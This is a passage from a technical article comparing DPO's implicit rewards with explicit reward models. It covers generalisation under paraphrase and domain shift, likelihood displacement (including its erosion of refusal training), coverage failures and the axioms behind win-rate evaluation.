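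Razin and colleagues produced this situation in an experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Computer scientists believe that finding such a cycle is much harder in general than checking one. Each prompt listed the vertices and edges of a graph with 10 vertices, and both responses were orderings of the vertices, of which only the preferred one formed a cycle. The researchers trained implicit and explicit rewards from Pythia 1B on 1,000 examples and tested them on 200 new graphs:

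| | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 99.3% | 98.0% |
| Correct cycles generated | 0 | – |

They sampled one response from the implicit reward's policy for every training and test graph, and none was a correct cycle. The result held for other values of $\beta$ and other learning rates. The test accuracies differ by only two or three pairs out of 200, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the implicit reward was not at a disadvantage than that it had an advantage.

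The pairs may have been fairly easy to rank. Under the researchers' procedure, a graph has on average 17 of the 45 possible edges. If the incorrect orderings were random, about six of their ten steps would use an edge that does not exist, and spotting one is enough to reject the ordering. A harder checking task could still reveal a difference in how quickly the two reward models learn. The theorem and the experiment do rule out the claim that an implicit reward cannot rank well until its model can write well. On the separate question of why DPO-trained models write worse than models trained with RLHF, Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generation may help explain the gap.

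Limited capacity does not explain the gap either, at least in their later experiments on chat and mathematics. In those experiments, the implicit and explicit rewards both fitted the training pairs with accuracy above 99%, yet they still differed on new pairs. This is evidence against the workshop paper's suggestion that DPO lags because it is harder to fit. It also makes it unlikely that the gap arose because the policy had too few parameters to represent the preferences, the problem Gopalan and colleagues identified.

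### What an implicit reward learns from a single token

Razin and colleagues instead attribute the gap to how each reward changes during training. The effect is easiest to see when every response is a single token. Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, with "yes" as the preferred response and "no" as the rejected one.

A language model has an output matrix $U$ with one row for each token in its vocabulary. To predict the next token after a prompt, it takes the inner product of each row with the hidden representation of the prompt, $h_x$, and turns the results into probabilities with the softmax function:

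$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \langle U_y, h_x \rangle - \log \sum_v e^{\langle U_v, h_x \rangle}$$

The sum over the vocabulary, called the normaliser, makes the probabilities add up to one. It depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it is the same for "yes" and "no" and cancels from the reward margin. Writing $U^0$ for the output matrix before training, and assuming for now that training leaves the hidden representations alone, the margin is

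$$\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) = \beta\,\big\langle (U_{y_w} - U^0_{y_w}) - (U_{y_l} - U^0_{y_l}),\; h_x \big\rangle$$

Only two rows of the matrix appear in this expression. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes only those rows:

$$U_{y_w} \leftarrow U_{y_w} + \eta\beta g\, h_x, \qquad U_{y_l} \leftarrow U_{y_l} - \eta\beta g\, h_x$$

where $g$ is the weight that shrinks as the margin grows. The rows for "certainly" and "nope" stay exactly where they were. Their probabilities do change, because the normaliser changes, but both are multiplied by the same factor. Their implicit rewards are therefore equal, and the pair is a tie. However many examples of "yes" and "no" the model trains on, its implicit reward will rank "certainly" against "nope" with 50% accuracy.

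This happens even if the model already represents "yes" and "certainly" as near synonyms. In the one-token case, the model computes $h_x$ from the prompt alone. The response only determines which row of the output matrix is used, and training has not updated the rows for new tokens.

### What an explicit reward learns from the same pair

An explicit reward model reads the response before computing its score, $\langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$, and uses the same vector $u$ for every response. If only $u$ changes, a training step on one pair changes the reward of any other response $\bar y$ to any prompt $\bar x$ by

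$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \big\rangle$$

The reward rises if the new response's representation is more aligned with that of the preferred response than with that of the rejected one. For example, suppose the representations have two coordinates, with "yes" at (1, 0), "no" at (−1, 0), "certainly" at (0.9, 0.3) and "nope" at (−0.8, 0.2). The difference between "yes" and "no" is (2, 0), so the step changes the reward of "certainly" by $+1.8\,\eta g$ and that of "nope" by $-1.6\,\eta g$. The explicit reward now ranks the new pair correctly, although neither word appeared in training.

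This transfer depends on the pretrained model placing words with similar meanings close together. If "certainly" had been nearer to "no", the explicit reward would have ranked the pair the wrong way round. Razin and colleagues consider the direction that separates the preferred from the rejected training responses by the widest margin. They prove that, with enough training, the explicit reward correctly ranks every pair that this direction ranks correctly.

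### How a paraphrase can lose reward

For responses of several tokens, an implicit reward can do worse than fail to transfer. A training step on a preferred response can lower the reward of another response with the same meaning. With fixed representations, Razin and colleagues show that the effect is a sum over every pairing of a position $k$ in the new response $\bar y$ with a position $l$ in the training response $y$. Each pairing contributes the similarity of the two contexts (the inner product of their hidden representations) multiplied by a coefficient:

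$$\rho_{k,l} = \mathbf{1}[\bar y_k = y_l] - \pi(\bar y_k \mid x, y_{<l}) - \pi(y_l \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}) + \sum_v \pi(v \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k})\,\pi(v \mid x, y_{<l})$$

The notation $y_{<l}$ means the tokens before position $l$. Pairings with the preferred response add to the new response's reward, and pairings with the rejected response subtract from it.

The coefficient is positive when the two tokens are the same, but it can be negative when they differ. Suppose two similar contexts both give "yes" a probability of 50% and "certainly" 30%, and spread the rest thinly over other words. If the training response and the new response both contain "yes" at this point, the coefficient is $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.34 = 0.34$. If the new response contains "certainly" instead, the coefficient is $0 - 0.3 - 0.5 + 0.34 = -0.46$. Training the model to prefer "yes" then lowers the reward of "certainly".

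This happens because raising one token's probability at a position takes probability from others. The negative terms are largest when each word is likely in the other's place, as is often true of synonyms. In the one-token case, the contributions from the preferred and rejected responses combine to shift all unseen tokens equally, so they tie. In longer responses the contexts differ, so the contributions need not balance, and a good paraphrase can get a lower reward than a bad one.

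The workshop paper proposes removing the softmax from DPO, which would solve part of this problem. If representations are still fixed, only the first term of the coefficient would remain, so training on "yes" would no longer push "certainly" down, but it would not push it up either. In the one-token case, removing the softmax would change nothing, because the normaliser already cancels. The paper reports that the change makes implicit rewards more effective, but on this analysis it would not give them the transfer between synonyms that explicit rewards have.

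### A test with reworded answers

Razin and colleagues tested the prediction with prompts from Persona, a dataset of statements that a model can agree or disagree with. They wrote four responses that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They trained both kinds of reward to prefer agreement on 80 prompts, updating all the parameters, including those that produce the hidden representations. They then evaluated the rewards on the original responses and on paraphrases.

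| Responses | Prompts | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training | 100% | 100% |
| Original | New | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 2.2% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | New | 1.9% | 100% |

These are averages over four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, each trained three times. The implicit reward generalised perfectly to new prompts but almost always ranked the paraphrases backwards. Changing $\beta$ or the learning rate made no important difference. Before training, the models' representations already separated agreement from disagreement in the paraphrases. The dividing direction was correct for all pairs in the instruction-tuned models and for about 97% in the others, so the information was available, but only the explicit reward used it.

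An accuracy of 2% is much worse than the 50% that the one-token theorem predicts for unseen tokens, and the opening words of the responses may explain why. Two of the four original disagreeing responses begin "My judgement", so training lowers the probability of "My" as an opening word. The agreeing paraphrases, which should win, begin "My response would be". The disagreeing paraphrases begin "I lean toward", and none of the original responses opens with "I".

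If this is the main cause, the experiment clearly shows an implicit reward following a superficial cue, but the near-total reversal is specific to these sentences. Other paraphrases might have produced an accuracy closer to 50%. The explicit reward could also have learned that "My" signals disagreement, but it ranked every pair correctly.

### Results on ordinary preference data

Ordinary responses are longer and more varied, and a paraphrase shares many common words with the original. Razin and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on UltraFeedback, using six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each kind of reward three times per model, on 2,000 pairs.

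They tested the rewards on 200 held-out pairs and on three altered versions of them, in which GPT-4.1 had paraphrased both responses or translated them into French or Spanish. They call these changes token-level shifts, because the words change while the meaning stays roughly the same. They checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and found that 39 had kept their meaning. For a domain shift, they used the mathematics and code pairs from RewardBench, and RewardMATH, a separate set of mathematics pairs.

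| Test pairs | Type of test | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | In distribution | 64.6% | 75.2% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | Token-level shift | 57.9% | 68.7% |
| UltraFeedback, French | Token-level shift | 61.6% | 64.5% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | Token-level shift | 61.2% | 66.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | Domain shift | 73.7% | 51.3% |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 59.3% | 59.4% |
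| RewardBench code | Domain shift | 83.0% | 75.4% |

On average, the explicit reward scored 66.5% under the token-level shifts, and the implicit reward scored 60.2%. Under the domain shifts, the implicit reward scored higher, at 72.0% compared with 62.1%. On the paraphrased pairs, the explicit reward was more accurate in all 18 comparisons between runs from the same model.

In Razin and colleagues' results, implicit rewards are less accurate than explicit rewards under token-level shifts. This differs somewhat from their conclusion that implicit rewards are less robust to these shifts. Paraphrasing the original pairs lowered the accuracy of both rewards by practically the same amount, 6.7 points for the implicit reward and 6.5 for the explicit. Translation lowered the explicit reward's accuracy more. The gap between the two averages 6.3 points under token-level shifts, down from 10.6 points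 on the original wording.

The explanation is consistent with this, because new responses to new prompts already use different words from the training responses. Razin and colleagues therefore regard the ordinary held-out test as closer to a token-level shift than to a domain shift. But the experiment then doesn't isolate the effect of rewording. If the rewards differed only in their reliance on particular tokens, paraphrasing should widen the gap. Rewriting both responses with the same model may also remove real differences in the quality of the prose, which would lower both accuracies for another reason.

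### The amount of training data

The 10.6-point gap on held-out UltraFeedback pairs is surprising, since the explicit reward never led by as much as 3 points on that test in Lin and colleagues' experiments. The most obvious difference between the experiments is that Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 pairs, while Lin and colleagues trained on about 100,000.

Reliance on tokens could explain why dataset size would matter. A reward that transfers poorly between different wordings needs more of them in its training data, so it should improve more with a larger dataset. A set of 100,000 pairs will include most common ways of phrasing a good or bad answer. However, the two studies also used different models, values of $\beta$ and numbers of passes through the data, so comparing them cannot establish the cause.

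A theoretical result points in the same direction. According to Razin and colleagues, Shi and colleagues constructed a setting in which an explicit reward needs fewer samples than an implicit one to learn the true reward. The setting uses unusual forms for both rewards and an estimation method designed for that particular true reward, so the result proves that a gap in sample efficiency is possible but does not identify its cause in ordinary language models.

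### Training on mathematics

Razin and colleagues also trained both rewards on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH and ran the same seven tests. The mathematics pairs from RewardBench now counted as a token-level shift, because they contain the same kind of content in different words. Chat and code became domain shifts.

| Test pairs | Type of test | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardMATH | In distribution | 97.2% | 97.1% |
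| RewardBench mathematics | Token-level shift | 51.5% | 98.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 47.5% | 48.7% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | Domain shift | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| UltraFeedback, French | Domain shift | 47.5% | 48.4% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | Domain shift | 46.2% | 48.5% |
| RewardBench code | Domain shift | 74.0% | 60.4% |

The difference between the implicit and explicit rewards is larger on the RewardBench mathematics pairs than in any of the paper's other experiments on real data. Both rewards fit the training task almost perfectly, but only the explicit reward generalised to another collection of mathematics problems.

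It is less certain that the explicit reward had learned mathematics. It scored higher on the other collection than on held-out pairs from its own, and the average includes models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Some property that is easier to detect than correctness, such as writing style, probably distinguishes the preferred solutions in both collections. If so, the explicit reward recognised that property in new wording and the implicit reward did not. That would still fit the theory, but 98.8% would be a poor estimate of how well the explicit reward judges mathematical reasoning.

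The result on the same 200 pairs reversed after training on UltraFeedback, with the implicit reward scoring 73.7% and the explicit reward only 51.3%. Accuracy on this test set evidently depends on what can be learned about it from the training data, as well as on the type of reward.

### Other differences between the two rewards

Two other differences could matter. An implicit reward uses representations from the middle of the response, which are computed from only part of the answer and may misrepresent the whole. It also subtracts the reference model's log-probability.

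Razin and colleagues tested both possibilities with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained on UltraFeedback. They built an explicit reward that averages the representations at all positions in the response, and trained an implicit reward with no reference model. Both variants behaved like the originals, in that the explicit rewards were more accurate under token-level shifts and the implicit rewards were as good or better under domain shifts. They tested only one model, and they note that intermediate representations could still cause problems on tasks where the last token can reverse the meaning of a response.

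The result for the reference model does not conflict with the finding in *RM-Bench* that implicit rewards lose accuracy without the reference model. *RM-Bench* trained with the reference model and then removed it from the score, which changes what the score means. Razin and colleagues left it out of training too, so they measured the same quantity that the model was trained on.

A third type of reward comes from an explicit generative reward model, which reads the prompt and response, followed by a question asking whether the answer is correct. Its score is the probability of "Yes" as the next token. Like an implicit reward, it uses the output matrix and the softmax, but it scores the same token for every response.

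After training on UltraFeedback, generative rewards scored 71.4% in distribution, 66.6% under token-level shifts and 61.6% under domain shifts. These scores are much closer to those of the ordinary explicit reward than to those of the implicit one. After training on RewardMATH, generative rewards scored 91.8% on RewardBench mathematics. The softmax alone is therefore unlikely to cause the gap. Unlike the other two rewards, the implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of the response's own tokens. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the generative models used a different training loss.

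### Why implicit rewards sometimes do better out of distribution

Lin and colleagues found that implicit rewards do worse than explicit ones on data from outside the training distribution, while Razin and colleagues found them 9.9 points better, on average, under a domain shift. This is partly because "out of distribution" covers different kinds of change. Lin and colleagues mostly moved from one collection of chat or general questions to another. The wording and topics changed, but much of what makes an answer good stayed the same, so the explicit reward's ability to generalise to new wording should help. That ability is less useful in a move from chat to mathematics or code, which changes what makes an answer good.

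About three quarters of the domain-shift advantage comes from the RewardBench mathematics pairs, on which the explicit reward was near chance. On RewardMATH, which also tests mathematics, the two rewards tied. The advantage also conflicts with the results of Lin and colleagues, whose implicit reward did much worse than the explicit one on RewardBench's mathematics and code after training on UltraFeedback. They used a single 2-billion-parameter model and far more training data, and neither study shows which of these differences matters.

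The implicit reward's advantage is more consistent on code, where it led by 7.6 points after training on UltraFeedback and by 13.6 after training on RewardMATH. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open, but sensitivity to particular tokens may help when the two responses are nearly identical. If a correct and a faulty program differ in only a few tokens, their final representations may be almost the same, which would make them hard to distinguish with an explicit reward. An implicit reward adds up changes token by token, so the shared parts largely cancel and the faulty tokens carry more weight. This might also help explain why implicit rewards did better on *RM-Bench*, where the rejected response usually contains a specific error. Testing this explanation would require an experiment that varies how many tokens separate the two responses.

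### How far the theory reaches

The theorem about unseen tokens assumes that hidden representations stay fixed, every response is one token long, and both rewards can fit the training data perfectly. It covers only test responses that never appear in training. Real training changes the representations, and a large dataset will contain almost every word in an ordinary English response. An implicit reward trained on English pairs still ranked 61.6% of the French pairs correctly, so some of what it learned transfers to different words.

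If the representations also change during training, the update for each reward contains the same terms plus others that depend on the network's architecture and are hard to interpret. These extra terms could in principle counteract the reliance on tokens, but they did not in the Persona experiment, where the researchers trained every parameter and the implicit reward still failed.

Implicit rewards can still generalise well to unseen prompts when the possible responses stay the same. Shawn Im and Yixuan Li prove this under conditions similar to the theorem's, in a result that Razin and colleagues cite. The Persona results fit both theorems, with perfect accuracy on new prompts and near-total failure on new wording. A DPO-trained model might therefore be reliable at judging answers with a fixed format, such as yes or no, but less reliable at judging free text.

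### A reply from research on reasoning

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies process rewards, which score the individual steps of a solution. An implicit reward seems well suited to this because it is already a sum of one log-ratio per token. The paper accepts that implicit rewards may rely on superficial cues, but argues that the log-ratio form is not intrinsically unsuitable and that the usual training does not prepare it for scoring partial responses.

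Gao and colleagues point out that training constrains only a solution's total reward. If a correct solution has two steps and a total reward of 1, the steps could contribute 0 and 1, or 2 and −1, and the loss would be the same. A model can therefore score complete solutions well while assigning credit to the wrong steps. Their method instead trains the average log-ratio up to each token to predict whether the solution will eventually be correct.

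With Qwen3 0.6B, this raised the average F1 score on ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating errors in reasoning, from 27.8 for a DPO-trained reward to 39.1. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the accuracy in finding the earliest wrong step in flawed solutions and the accuracy in reporting no error in correct ones. ProcessBench solutions also differ in format from the training solutions, so the gain suggests that a log-ratio can become more robust to superficial changes when its training matches its use. The benefit was smaller for choosing the best of several complete answers, where accuracy rose from 25.1% to 28.1%. That task is closer to the one in which Razin and colleagues found the gap.

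## Why ranking given pairs well does not imply writing well

In the Hamiltonian cycle experiment, the model ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly but never generated a correct cycle. Finding such cycles is unusually hard, but a model can rank pairs well and still write poorly even when there are only three possible responses, all easy to write.

Four premises are needed to infer that a model writes well from the fact that it ranks held-out pairs correctly. The reasoning is that such a model has learned what people prefer and computes its rankings from the same probabilities it samples from, so it should write more of what people prefer. For this to follow, the pairs must cover the kinds of response the policy generates, and the probability that training takes from rejected responses must go to good ones. The reward margins must also have roughly the right size as well as the right sign, and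 the labels must track quality.

### Where the inference holds

Ranking well does imply writing well if the policy is at the exact optimum of the DPO objective and was trained on true preferences that cover every response. Its implicit reward then ranks every pair as the true rewards do, and training moves probability from worse responses to better ones. Its win rate against the reference model is therefore at least 50%, provided the judge's choices follow the same rewards.

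For example, suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.72, 0.26 and 0.02. A judge who always picks the better response, and splits ties evenly, prefers this policy to the reference model 64% of the time. A policy that always writes A has the highest possible win rate, which is only 77.5% because it ties with the reference model 45% of the time.

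In this case, reaching the optimum gives a policy both high implicit reward accuracy and a good win rate. Neither causes the other, so a policy that has not reached the optimum can have one without the other.

### Two examples with three responses

Keep the same three responses, but let the training data contain only the pair A and B. Suppose training changes the policy as follows:

| Response | Reference model | Policy after training | Chance of beating a response from the reference model |
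|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 0.45 | 0.20 | 77.5% |
| B | 0.45 | 0.02 | 32.5% |
| C (worst) | 0.10 | 0.78 | 5.0% |

The policy gives A ten times the probability of B, so it ranks the pair correctly. The implicit reward does too, because B's probability fell by a larger factor than A's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss on the pair drops from 0.693 to 0.585. But the policy now generates C 78% of the time, and its win rate against the reference model is $0.20 \times 0.775 + 0.02 \times 0.325 + 0.78 \times 0.05$, or about 20%.

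The reverse can happen when the response missing from the data is the best one. Call it D:

| Response | Reference model | Policy after training | Chance of beating a response from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (best) | 0.10 | 0.94 | 95.0% |
| A | 0.45 | 0.02 | 67.5% |
| B (worst) | 0.45 | 0.04 | 22.5% |

This policy ranks A and B wrongly by both probability and implicit reward, and the loss on the pair rises to 0.728. Yet its win rate is about 92%. DPO would not produce this policy from the A–B pair alone, because the loss went up, but a model trained on thousands of pairs can get worse on one of them while improving on most prompts.

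In both examples, the two responses in the data end up with little combined probability, 22% in one and 6% in the other, so their order has almost no influence on what the model writes.

### Coverage

Song and colleagues show that DPO needs global coverage. Conversely, global coverage limits the harm from errors in the implicit reward. If that reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on responses drawn from the data, the policy falls short of the optimal value of the RLHF objective by at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is the largest factor by which any policy under consideration can raise a response's probability above its probability in the data. When $C$ is 2, a small average error guarantees a small shortfall, but when $C$ is a million, the bound is too loose to be useful, because the policy may concentrate on the responses where the reward is wrong.

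Song and colleagues show that when coverage fails, a small error in the implicit reward can be enough to make a model generate badly. Suppose there are three possible responses, but the reference model produces only two of them, so the data contains only those two. If the implicit reward is too low by the same amount, $\delta$, on both, the difference between them is still exactly right, and the DPO loss is at its minimum. But each has only $e^{-\delta/\beta}$ of the probability it should have, and the rest must go to the third response. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the third response gets 63% of the probability, however bad it is.

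Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a similar counterexample, in which a policy puts 90% of its probability on a response that the reference model never writes and still minimises the DPO loss. They prove that every policy PPO can reach with a reward model fitted to the same data also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach every policy that does so. Song and colleagues object that such constructions let the implicit reward be arbitrarily wrong, so their own version keeps the error small. In both versions, the reference model gives the third response zero probability. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the practical danger comes from responses that are very rare under the reference model.

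In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that response was missing from the data. The explicit reward model made similar mistakes on missing responses, but PPO's KL penalty on the policy's own samples kept the probability of those responses low.

Adding the same penalty to DPO directly tests whether this matters for real text. Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) uses the DPO loss on the existing pairs and a KL penalty on fresh samples, which need no labels. For Reddit summaries by Pythia 2.8B, it lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. Llama 3 8B Instruct gained less on AlpacaEval 2, where its length-controlled win rate rose from 28.4% to 30.7%. Both methods used the same labelled pairs, so the improvement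 came from controlling what the policy does outside them. HyPO still did worse than online RLHF on summaries, and Song and colleagues suggest that a learned reward function may generalise better. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes another approach, iterative DPO, which extends coverage itself by labelling new responses from the current policy.

### Likelihood displacement

The 20% example needed the probability of the preferred response to fall during training, which is common. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this likelihood displacement and defined it as a fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses while the training loss also falls. The paper calls displacement benign if the probability goes to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, still describes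 displacement as a structural result of the gradients in DPO and related methods.

Earlier explanations pointed to limited model capacity, or to interactions between many training examples or many tokens. Razin and colleagues removed these complications by training on one prompt with one-token answers. They took statements from the Persona dataset, fine-tuned each model to give the preferred answer, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives some of the largest falls during training, averaged over ten prompts:

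| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens with the opposite meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none notable |

In the last row, the probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes", so even a near-total loss did no harm. The loss was harmful when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings.

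The mechanism depends on changes to the hidden representation of the prompt, $h_x$, which the earlier one-token analysis held fixed. A DPO step moves $h_x$ in the direction $U_{y_w} - U_{y_l}$, the difference between the two tokens' rows in the output matrix. The score of any other token $z$, before the softmax, then changes in proportion to

$$\langle U_z,\; U_{y_w} - U_{y_l} \rangle$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that each row is a single number for how affirmative the token is, with "Yes" at 2, "No" at −2 and "Never" at −3. The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, so a training step that favours "No" over "Never" pushes the model towards affirmation. This changes the scores of "Yes", "No" and "Never" in proportion to +2, −2 and −3. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. Training also raises the row for "No" directly, which counteracts this effect, but the probability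 of the preferred token still fell in every run.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues show that the similarity of the hidden representations matters too. They measure it with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden representations along the preferred response and $H_l$ the sum along the rejected one, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

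A higher score means more similar responses and, according to the theory, more displacement. This prediction held when models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from five points in a ranking by score. Each higher-scoring group produced more severe displacement, and training on the lowest-scoring group made preferred responses more likely. Edit distance, which an earlier paper had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

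### The effect on refusals

Razin and colleagues then trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, they sampled two responses from the model and labeled a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal. If both or neither refused, a reward model chose the preferred response. Training lowered the loss, but it also lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts, from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result.

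Both models usually refused initially, so for more than 70% of prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal to another is like training it to prefer "No" to "Never", and much of the probability that refusals lost went to compliant responses. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so mistakes in choosing between similar responses were not the cause.

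Their remedy is to train only on pairs with low length-adjusted scores. Keeping the lowest-scoring 5% prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of preferred responses also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less. Filtering requires discarding most of the data, because refusal rates fell again when the researchers kept more than 15% of the pairs. They also avoided the problem without filtering by using human-labeled responses from a varied set of models, which suggests that collecting more distinct pairs is the better solution where it is affordable.

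*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) disputes the practice of discarding difficult pairs. Its method keeps them and borrows from curriculum learning, which controls the order of training examples. With Llama 3 8B and UltraFeedback, the method outperformed two modified DPO losses designed to stop displacement. This result is a reason not to filter ordinary chat data heavily, but it is weaker evidence about refusals, where a model can learn little from two near-identical responses and displacement can easily shift probability towards compliance.

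### Where the probability goes

A second mechanism, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the squeezing effect, shifts probability to the output that is already most likely. Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and one gradient step of size 1 pushes down the last. The step raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the new probabilities are 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.2%. The top token gains 8 points, and most of its gain comes from the two middle tokens because the rejected token had only 1 point to lose.

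In DPO's one-token case, the push towards the preferred token cancels the squeezing effect exactly. In longer responses, the cancellation is incomplete because the model predicts tokens from different contexts once the two responses differ. The remaining squeezing may be harmless if the model's most likely output is good. Squeezing is stronger when the rejected response is already very unlikely, which is a particular risk with off-policy pairs.

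The harm also depends on how many good alternatives exist. A question about holiday plans has many acceptable answers, but a mathematics problem has few correct ones, so any probability that a correct answer loses is more likely to shift to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this as one reason why several studies found that DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

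### When displacement improves the text

DPO often improves general instruction following even though preferred responses become less likely, and Razin and colleagues infer that this displacement is often benign for instruction following. Song and colleagues argue that it can even be desirable, because if the best response is absent from the data, the policy can make it more likely only by taking probability from the responses that are present, including the preferred ones.

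This requires the model to generalise from the pairs it has seen. Suppose the policy describes three responses by two features, with values of (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and their rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper's printed example mistakenly makes the first response the best, but the argument works only if the third is.) The data compare only the first two responses and prefer the second. From this comparison, the policy learns to favour the second feature, which the third response has most of. With $\beta = 1$ and equal starting probabilities, the optimal policy lowers the probability of the preferred second response from 33% to 1% and raises that of the third to 99%.

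Song and colleagues ran a larger version with 100 responses, half of which appeared in the data. DPO and an online reinforcement learning method both made the best response more likely, although it was missing from the data, while the preferred responses became less likely. When they removed the shared features, DPO still moved probability to missing responses, but with no information about which were good. Whether displacement helps therefore depends on how well the implicit reward generalises, and it often generalises less well than an explicit one.

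Some displacement may also change the model's output less than the drop in likelihood suggests. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) examined how the log-probability of each token changed in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Most tokens moved by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the worst-affected token in a response typically fell by about 10. A fall of that size in one token makes the entire response about 22,000 times less likely, even if the model would still write something very similar with a different word in that place. Im and colleagues suggest that this explains how DPO can improve text while lowering the likelihood of preferred responses.

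A proposed penalty keeps the combined probability of the two responses in a pair close to its starting value, using length-normalised probabilities. In the three-response examples, if A and B had to keep their combined 90%, the best achievable win rate would be about 70% in both cases, which is far better than the policy that drifted to C but worse than the one that moved to D. In practice the penalty seems to help more than it hurts, as it raised Llama 3.1's AlpacaEval 2 score by a relative 20% or more. Preventing displacement doesn't always improve the text, though. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tested a loss that clearly reduced displacement, but describes its results on standard benchmarks only as competitive with DPO's.

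### The size of the margins

Even if the implicit reward ranks every possible pair of responses correctly, the policy may barely beat the reference model. Its win rate is at least 50%, because it has shifted probability towards better responses, but the shift may be small. For example, if the probabilities of A, B and C move from 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 to 0.46, 0.45 and 0.09, the policy ranks all three pairs correctly on both measures but wins only 50.7% of the time. The optimal policy calculated earlier has the same perfect accuracy and wins 64% of the time.

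Large margins are harmful when some of the rankings are wrong, because the policy's probabilities depend exponentially on the implicit reward divided by $\beta$. One badly overrated response can therefore dominate the policy's output, but ranking accuracy counts every misranked pair equally. With a million possible responses, overrating a single one would affect a tiny share of pairs, yet the policy could generate it nearly every time.

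### What the labels measure

Suppose raters always choose the longer of two responses, and the longer one is worse in 30% of pairs. A model that learned only to prefer longer responses would agree with every label but prefer the better response in only 70% of pairs. The error can be worse when the model generates text, because its responses can be longer than any in the data, and at those lengths adding more text may no longer be associated with quality at all.

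Win rate can miss this problem. If the judge has the same bias as the raters, accuracy and win rate can rise together while the text gets worse. Chen and colleagues caution that language models used as judges have various biases and often fail to notice when a response violates its instructions. Human judgments also vary with who is in the group. A high win rate is closer to the goal than high accuracy on fixed pairs, but it still measures a particular judge's preferences.

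### Why only a form of win rate meets two basic conditions

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, express the difference between ranking and writing as a theorem. They ask what an evaluation must look like if it relies only on preference data. Such an evaluation takes a model, a distribution of prompts, a population of raters and an opponent (the "anchor"), and returns a number. They impose two conditions on the evaluation.

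Preference-consistency covers the simplest case, with one prompt, a model that always gives one response and an opponent that always gives another. The score must then be an increasing function $h$ of the probability that raters prefer the model's response. Prevalence-consistency requires the score of a mixture to be the average of its components' scores, weighted by how often each occurs. If a model behaves like model 1 30% of the time and like model 2 the other 70%, its score must be 0.3 times model 1's score plus 0.7 times model 2's. The same applies to mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

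The proof is short. Any distribution over a discrete set of responses is a mixture of models that each give a single response, and the same is true of prompts and opponents. Prevalence-consistency therefore reduces the score to a weighted average over single cases, and preference-consistency fixes the value of each case. The only possible result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}\big[h\big(p(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\big]$$

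where $\pi_0$ is the opponent. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate.

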